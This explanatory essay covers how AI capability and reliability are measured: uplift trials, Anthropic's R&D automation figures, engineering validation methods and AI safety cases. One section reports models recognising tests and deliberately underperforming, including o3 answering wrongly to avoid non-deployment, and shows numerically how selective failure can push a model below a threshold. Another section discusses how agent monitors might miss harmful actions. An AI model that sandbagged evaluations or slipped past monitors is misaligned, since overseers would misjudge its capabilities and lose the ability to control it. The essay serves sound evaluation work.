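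A randomised trial of this kind measures *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people with only ordinary tools, such as web search. If 30% of the people with AI and 20% of those without it complete a task, the uplift is 1.5.

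The ratio can mislead when success is rare. If nobody in a comparison group of 76 succeeds, a single success with AI makes the uplift infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has made a new ability possible. But zero successes out of 76 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 4%, by the 3/*n* rule, so one success in the other group may be due to chance.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

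In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest published trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

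The trial randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and internet access, and 76 to a group with internet access only. The AI group had the strongest models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Before the assignment, everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. Their only laboratory training was in safety. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

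The researchers had announced in advance that the main result would be how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing the virus. They counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, except in the last row of this table:

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
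| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI access therefore didn't raise the completion rate, but it may have helped with growing cells. If it had no effect there, a lead at least as large as the one in the second row would occur by chance about 6% of the time. For regular attenders the figure is 2.5%, but that comparison is less reliable because leaving out the people who dropped out can undo the random assignment. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

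Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the ones before it. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

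### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence. If one more person had finished in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the AI group would have led five to four. The 95% interval for the uplift runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs imply an uplift slightly above 2, which the interval doesn't exclude. But the trial does exclude completion rates of 27% or 40% with AI, because only four of 77 participants succeeded and the true rate is therefore unlikely to be above about 13%. The models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks.

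A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power in safety research, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. A trial with the usual two-sided test would need about 525 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

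They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small enough trial will almost never find a significant difference. They recommend an equivalence test, in which the evaluator decides in advance how much uplift would be tolerable and claims safety only if the whole interval is below that limit. The laboratory trial would pass with a limit of 3 and fail with a limit of 2. Vaccaro and colleagues use 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that should cause concern. A threshold of 5 is hard to justify as a general rule, because a doubling also matters if many people might try.

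Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that the more frequent successes on some tasks could inform the estimate for the others. According to this model, AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62 (its upper end is the same as before by coincidence), and the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its estimate is for a single task. A real project would also require setting up a laboratory, obtaining the materials and connecting the steps, none of which the trial included.

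### Why written tests had promised more

The researchers picked these models for their strong scores on written biology tests. On one such test, an OpenAI model had matched a team of virologists two months before the trial began. Anyone who used that score to predict the trial's result would probably have expected a much larger uplift.

Experts write the questions in such tests, so the questions use the correct technical terms and include the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognise a bad answer. The models gave participants usable step-by-step help with growing cells but often gave wrong information for the cloning task. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the other group but didn't request the right ones more often.

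Some of the work is also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Better elicitation might have produced a larger effect. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. This comparison wasn't randomised, and people may have asked for more help because they were struggling, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from heavier use. The trial can't distinguish information the models lacked from information novices failed to get out of them.

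Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the AI system does the task alone. This is hard to arrange in a laboratory without robots, but easy for engineering documents. Suppose 20% of junior engineers' cable schedules comply with the code when they work alone, 50% comply when they work with an AI system, and 60% of the system's own schedules comply. A trial without the AI-only condition would show an uplift of 2.5, which looks excellent, but would not show that the system does better without the juniors.

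No comparable trial of models from 2026 appears to have been published. Trials of this size are slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 while this trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. To avoid a new trial for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression fitted to past trials. Fitting the regression would take several trials with different models, because each trial provides only one data point. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models and to novices with four hours of training, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

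### Records from AI development

Records of supervised work avoid some of these problems. The jobs are real, the files are as messy as usual, and new results arrive every week. AI development has some of the most detailed published records. A live trial in this field would let an AI system direct a full-scale training run, which uses a lot of computing power and is expensive to repeat. Developers instead use AI systems for parts of the work while their staff supervise.

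At each release, Anthropic asks its new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

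Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an R&D Automation Index intended to measure how much of the company's real work its models do. The index runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic assigned the levels from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and over 90% was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

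Despite these figures, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September. METR's measurement of 1.9 times is also far below 52.

### How a 52-fold gain can fit with less than a doubling

The calculation is the same as for the project that spent half its time waiting for experiments. Suppose a share *f* of the time goes into work that AI makes *s* times faster, and the rest is unchanged. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

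1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up only 40% of the job, the results are:

| That 40% becomes faster by | Time for the whole job | Whole job becomes faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 80% of before | 1.25 times |
| 3 times | 73% | 1.36 times |
| 10 times | 64% | 1.56 times |
| 52 times | 61% | 1.65 times |
| any amount, with no limit | 60% | 1.67 times |

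Speeding up 40% of a job by 52 times instead of 3 times makes the whole job only about 21% faster. Even if that 40% took no time, the job couldn't become twice as fast, because the remaining 60% takes more than half the original time.

The remaining work can also grow. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time, reviewing it 20%, and everything else 40%. If AI makes the writing 52 times faster but there is 50% more code to review, the project takes 0.8% + 30% + 40% = 70.8% of its former time. That makes it about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.65 times if the amount of review had stayed the same.

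The training-code task also leaves out the steps that people still do best, such as deciding which experiments are worth running and which results to trust. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also writes that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

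Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speed-up of real training. Suppose a model cuts the code's running time from 52 minutes to one, a 52-fold speed-up. If engineers had already cut the time to two minutes before the test, the same final code would be only a twofold speed-up. Engineers have probably removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code for a training run that costs millions. The task is therefore better for comparing models, which all start from the same code, than for predicting what a model would save in practice.

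A good result on a small task may also fail to carry over to a large one. In another Anthropic project, AI agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weaker model's own results and the stronger model's results after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

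The estimates of overall progress are also uncertain. METR based its figure of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Infobae reports that METR's overall estimate is about double, but that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The result also depends on which models the evaluators include. An Anthropic system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

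Studies of software firms by He and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues found a similar difference between activity and results, with activity rising far more than releases or downloads. More code doesn't help users until somebody tests and releases it, and a release changes little if few people download it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's report that its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

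Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to do that, so the estimate doesn't mean it saved four years of work.

### What workplace records hide

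Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models and chooses what to measure and when to publish it. Outsiders can rarely check the underlying documents. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 with internal data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL. Self-reported figures can therefore err in either direction. A company may want to impress customers, but it may also want to avoid the obligations that follow from crossing a safety threshold.

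Anthropic's models also rated the work for the R&D Automation Index, and a Claude model decides whether a coding session succeeded. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A judge with the same blind spots as the model it rates will miss some failures, as with the AI judges of engineering documents. Engineers could re-rate a random sample of the sessions to estimate how many.

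One of Anthropic's checks shows how much the choice of cases can affect the result. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that had access to the session's outcome preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If wrong turns made up a tenth of all decisions, the judge would prefer the models' suggestions in about 24% of all decisions. Anthropic says that the 64% is not a like-for-like comparison, but someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model has better judgement than the staff.

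People also bias the records when they choose which jobs to give an AI system. Suppose half of a firm's wiring jobs are easy and half are hard, and a system succeeds at 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. If the engineers give it only easy jobs, its recorded success rate will be 95%, although it would succeed at 67.5% of all jobs. As they come to trust it, they may give it harder jobs, and the recorded rate can fall even while the system improves.

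Human corrections are the hardest part to see. Suppose a system completes 60 of 100 jobs without help, completes another 35 only after engineers correct its work, and fails at five. If the firm records only whether each job was finished, the success rate is 95%. That figure is right if the firm keeps its engineers, but it would be dangerous to remove them on that basis. The figure of 26% for Anthropic's work at AL4 has the same limitation, since a person supervises all of that work. The index also doesn't show how much of the supervisor's time this takes.

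Automatic supervision can hide failures as well. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring program checked each action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint. With over a billion decisions that month, that is more than 21,000 blocked actions. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses much of what they try. A second program flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, but people look at only about 50 of them.

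A company can test such checks on past failures, because it already knows what went wrong. Anthropic ran its automatic code reviewer over old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. The published figure doesn't cover how often the reviewer objects to code that is fine, which matters to the engineers who have to respond.

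An engineering firm can avoid several of these weaknesses by keeping better records. For the power-distribution job, the firm could save the AI system's first complete package before anyone corrects it, then log each correction and how long it took. It could also randomly choose which jobs the system attempts, as METR's developer trial did with programming tasks. Engineers would still check every package before installation, so clients would face no extra risk. The firm would also learn how often the uncorrected package would have passed that check.

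## From test results to a claim about the real job

A firm that keeps such records learns how often an AI system's uncorrected package passes an engineer's check, but the client wants to know how often the installation would work for decades without a fault. Engineers have long dealt with such gaps, because nobody can test a spacecraft in every condition it will meet. They rely partly on simulations and have rules for deciding how far to trust them.

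### Verification, validation and uncertainty

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which the agency first developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, distinguishes *verification* from *validation*. Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly and meets its specification. Validation checks how well the results match the real world for the intended use. Engineers add *uncertainty quantification*, which the trade magazine Machine Design describes as a mathematical assessment of the uncertainties in both the simulation and the experiments, and of their effect on the result. The American engineering society ASME publishes standards for all three in its *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026), which includes a common vocabulary and a guide for solid mechanics, the study of how solid objects deform under load.

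Suppose a program calculates the voltage drop along a cable with a resistance of 0.5 ohms and a current of 20 amperes. The equation gives 10 volts, so verification means checking that the program returns 10. An electrician with an accurate meter then measures 10.8 volts on an installed cable. If the resistance is uncertain by 4% and the current by 5%, the combined uncertainty is √(4² + 5²) = 6.4%, so the calculation gives a range of 9.4 to 10.6 volts. The measurement is outside that range, so validation fails. A likely reason is that the program assumes a cable at 20°C. At 40°C, copper has about 8% more resistance, which gives 10.8 volts.

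In its handbook for the standard, NASA (2026) advises engineers to finish verification before they start validation. If a programming error had added 8% to every result, the program would have matched the electrician's measurement but been wrong for every cold cable. NASA also tells engineers to decide what counts as good agreement before comparing results, because otherwise they may accept worse agreement when money is short.

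NASA grades the evidence for validation on five levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough evidence |
| 1 | The model's concept is sound and addresses the problem |
| 2 | Some important results agree with measurements on a similar system |
| 3 | All important results agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range |
| 4 | All results agree with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, over its full range |

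A more detailed simulation can replace measurements, but only if it has reached the same level. For example, comparison with the fuller stent model can't raise the two-hour model above the fuller model's level. NASA also advises against combining validation grades with grades for other factors, such as verification, because the factors are largely independent. For instance, a program may solve its equations perfectly but have the wrong equations.

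The handbook's example of a validation domain comes from a program that predicts the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays when other parts of the station shade them. The program uses a simplified shape for the station, but its results agreed with telemetry and video from orbit. NASA rates this level 4 because the comparisons covered the full range of operation.

Such coverage is much harder to achieve for new designs. Testing three values for each of ten adjustable dimensions produces 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. NASA allows engineers to use a simulation outside its validation domain, which is often unavoidable in exploration and research, but urges them to extend the domain with further tests whenever they can.

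### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since September 1992, but its weapons laboratories must still assess every year whether the stockpile would work. They use simulations, which they check against records of more than a thousand earlier tests and against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

Their method is the *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. For each critical stage of a weapon's operation, the laboratories identify a quantity that must stay above a minimum. The margin *M* is the distance between the expected value and the minimum, and *U* is the combined uncertainty in those two values. The ratio *M*/*U* should be comfortably above 1.

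These numbers are invented because the real values are secret. Suppose a stage needs at least 100 units of energy, give or take 9, and the simulation predicts 130, give or take 12. The margin is 30, the combined uncertainty is √(9² + 12²) = 15, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If ageing lowers the predicted energy to 115, the ratio falls to 1, and the laboratory has to repair the weapon or reduce the uncertainty.

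The ratio isn't a probability, and its meaning depends on how the laboratory defines *U*. With normally distributed errors, a ratio of 2 implies a 2.3% chance of falling short if *U* is one standard deviation. If *U* is a 95% bound, which is about two standard deviations, the chance is about 0.004%.

Critics of the method object that *U* includes only the errors somebody has thought of. If the simulation leaves out an effect that removes 40 units, the weapon delivers 90 and fails, even though the calculated ratio is still 2. The first RoboBuilder simulator made this kind of error when it overrated friction pins, and a 20% allowance for uncertainty would not have covered it. The weapons laboratories can limit the danger by staying close to designs that worked in past explosions, because those explosions included every physical effect, known or not.

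### From a design to a designer

An AI system that designs buildings will produce designs that nobody has built yet, and its search may favour unusual ones. A successful test of one design is weak evidence about the next, which may fail for a different reason.

A firm can avoid part of this problem by certifying each design instead of the system that made it. This works for voltage drop, which validated calculations cover. But if no check covers misread drawings or contradictions in the client's brief, the firm still has to trust the system to handle them correctly.

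Evidence about a designer comes from a sample of jobs, so anyone making a claim from it should state which jobs the sample represents, including the kinds of building, the country and how complete the drawings were. They should also identify the system. Carro and colleagues list the details that matter, including the version, any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), settings, tools and computing budget.

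Even then, success on two jobs doesn't guarantee success on a job between them. A beam model that is accurate at loads of 5 and 10 kilonewtons will usually be accurate at 7, because the beam's behaviour changes smoothly with load. But AI systems can react strongly to small differences, as Opus 5 did to the wording of an answer form.

NASA's handbook treats an AI model that predicts physical behaviour much like any other statistical model. Engineers should examine its training data and test it on independent data. But the handbook does not cover generative AI tools, so it has no equivalent of NASA's five levels for a system that writes the design itself.

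### The argument that a system can't do something

Safety cases for AI have to deal with the designer problem too, since they concern everything a system might do for its users. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. The argument runs through five steps:

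| Step | What the developer claims in the template's example |
|---|---|
| Risk model | The easiest worrying case is a technical person without security expertise who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure |
| Proxy task | Exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws are a good indicator of help with such an attack |
| Threshold | The model doesn't raise that person's results to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |
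| Elicitation | The testers got as much out of the model as the attacker could |
| Conclusion | The model doesn't make known kinds of attack unacceptably likely |

Nobody can test in advance for new kinds of attack, so the template relies on monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and a way to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could come faster than the response, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't take it offline at all.

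The first step assumes that if a system fails at the easiest attack, it will also fail at harder ones. This assumption is reasonable for people but less so for AI systems, whose abilities can be very uneven. A model might be poor at the attack experts consider easiest but good at one they consider hard. The list of attacks may also be incomplete because governments keep some methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national security authorities to fill such gaps.

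In the second step, separate tests for finding and exploiting flaws may miss what a system can do when it combines the two. Developers who want to release a model also have a reason to choose tasks it does badly, so the template calls for outside review of the task selection.

To set the threshold, the developer has to know how well people at each skill level do without the model. Trials with volunteers can measure this, but volunteers may be better trained than real attackers, or try less hard. If the apprentices in the trial are unusually good, the threshold will be too high, and a dangerous model could stay below it.

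Adequate elicitation means improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. Goemans and colleagues also recommend that independent reviewers read the records of individual runs. But a government's hackers may have private data that the testers lack, and someone may invent better tools after the release. The developer can allow for this by requiring a margin between the model's score and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the model scores 45%, and later tools could add up to 20 points. The margin is 15 points and the uncertainty is 20, so the ratio from the stockpile method is 0.75, and the developer shouldn't claim that the model lacks the capability.

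The template treats each claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities. If the first four steps each have a 90% chance of being sound and are independent, there is a 66% chance that all four are. The other 34% is the chance that the argument fails to support its conclusion, not the probability that the model is dangerous, because the conclusion could still be true.

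### Systems that recognise a test

A model can also score low by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues regarded this as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

Later findings make it harder to dismiss the concern that models may recognize a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research described staged tests in which OpenAI's o3 read that a high score would prevent its deployment and then deliberately gave wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*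 concluded that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often. The staged tests show that a model can underperform on purpose, but not how often models do so in ordinary evaluations.

Deliberately failing only some tasks could be enough to reverse a test's conclusion. Suppose a model could solve 70% of the tasks in a test with a threshold of 60%. If it recognises 80% of the tasks as tests and chooses to fail half of those, it scores 42% and appears safely below the threshold.

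Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, because a model hiding an ability would then also have to resist the training. The method can fail if the solutions don't suit the way the model works, or if what it learns doesn't carry over to new tasks. Testers can also compare the model with smaller ones from the same family, since a score far below the trend would be suspicious.

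In engineering work, a system that recognises a test is more likely to cause the opposite error. It might check its calculations more carefully when it expects a grader, and the test would then overstate its reliability at work. A firm can guard against this by mixing finished projects, with their original folders and e-mails, into the system's normal jobs.

### Choosing stand-in tasks by similarity

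So far, the claim that a proxy task resembles the real one has rested mostly on expert judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring the resemblance. In their example, experts describe each task with 18 numbers, covering features such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it requires, and whether its effects are reversible. A formula that weights each number then gives a similarity score for any two tasks.

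Researchers would then test whether results on one task predict results on other tasks within a chosen range of similarity. The proposed bar is an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25, which means that the prediction accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on data that wasn't used to fit it.

That bar is low. The table assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 20 points on the real task:

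| *R*² | Correlation | 95% range around the predicted score | A system above the median on the proxy is also above it on the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±39 points | 50% of the time |
| 0.06 | 0.25 | ±38 points | 58% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | ±34 points | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | ±20 points | 83% |

A proxy that just meets the bar narrows the range by only 13%. The paper's appendix sets an even lower bar, a correlation of 0.25 (an *R*² of about 0.06), which narrows the range by 3%. These bars might be high enough to reject useless proxies, but they are too low for deciding that a system is safe.

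In the appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues take two biology tasks with a similarity of 0.78 and calculate an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. They chose the parameters behind this figure for illustration, and with the same parameters, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The similarity formula also needs revision, because doubling all the weights halves the score. The paper presents the scheme as an example that still needs testing.

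Validating a proxy is harder when the real task is dangerous, because it requires results on that task, which evaluators avoid collecting. They would have to validate proxies on harmless tasks and then extend the findings to less similar, dangerous ones, which resembles using a simulator outside its validation domain. An engineering firm can validate a proxy more easily by giving several AI systems a short test, recording how much rework their later cable schedules need, and checking whether the test scores predicted it.

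### A combined estimate

In this example with invented numbers, an AI system produces 1,000 designs and a simulator accepts 670 of them. The firm knows from earlier physical tests that the simulator accepts 95% of sound designs and 25% of unsound ones. The formula for false passes gives the share of sound designs as (0.67 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25) = 0.6, or 600 designs. The simulator accepts 570 of these and 100 of the 400 unsound ones, so about 85% of the accepted designs would work if built.

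An engineer then reviews the accepted designs. In trials with planted errors, the engineer detected 80% of unsound designs. For simplicity, we assume that the engineer never rejects a sound one. If the engineer's mistakes are independent of the simulator's, the engineer rejects 80 of the 100 unsound designs and 20 remain. The firm then builds 590 designs, of which 570 (97%) work.

The independence assumption is doubtful. The simulator and the engineer may both rely on the same wrong soil survey, or both overlook vibration. The trials measured the engineer's detection rate on unsound designs in general, but what matters here is the rate on those the simulator has accepted, which may be much harder to spot. This is how the result changes with the correlation between the two checks' misses on unsound designs:

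| Correlation | Unsound designs that pass both checks | Share of built designs that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 91% |
| 0.87 (the maximum) | 80 | 88% |

In every row, the simulator misses 25% of all unsound designs and the engineer would miss 20%. The rows differ only in how much these two groups of missed designs overlap. As the overlap grows, the share of built designs that fail rises from 3% to 12%. In the last row, the simulator also misses every unsound design that the engineer would miss.

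An error in the false-pass rate also changes the estimate. If the simulator actually accepts 40% of unsound designs, the same 670 acceptances imply only 49% of the designs are sound. The share of built designs that work is then 92% with independent checks and 84% with a correlation of 0.5.

Testing more designs would do little to reduce this uncertainty. Even if the firm had simulated only 100 designs and accepted 67, sampling error in the pass rate would move the first estimate of 97% only between about 94% and 98%. The firm would learn more by giving the engineer designs that passed the simulator but failed when built. RoboBuilder's corrected simulator accepted 29 such designs, and showing a reviewer only their plans could reveal how many of these failures a review would catch.

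### Ability, reliability and inability

An estimate like this supports a claim about reliability, meaning how often the system succeeds. To make that claim, the firm needs a representative sample of jobs, the error rates of each check and some idea of how much those errors overlap. The required success rate depends on the consequences of failure. Rates of 88% and 97% are both far too low for a client who can accept only one failure in 10,000.

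One built design that works is enough to show ability, even if the simulator that selected it accepts a quarter of all unsound designs. The evidence only has to show what the system did and what people corrected.

A claim that a system can't do something needs a different kind of grader from a claim that it can. A grader that rejects every doubtful design protects a client, but by failing some sound designs it may mislead a regulator who wants to know whether a system could carry out a dangerous procedure. The same score can also justify opposite decisions. On PLE, 41.3% of Opus 5.5's items met every hard constraint. A client would consider the system far too unreliable to use without review, but if the items were steps in a dangerous procedure, a regulator couldn't call it incapable of them.

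The number of attempts also matters. A client builds an office once, but someone with harmful intentions may be able to try repeatedly. If a system fails all 50 attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be 6%. At that rate, a user who made 20 independent attempts would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, so anyone who claims that a system can't do a task has to state how many attempts the claim covers.
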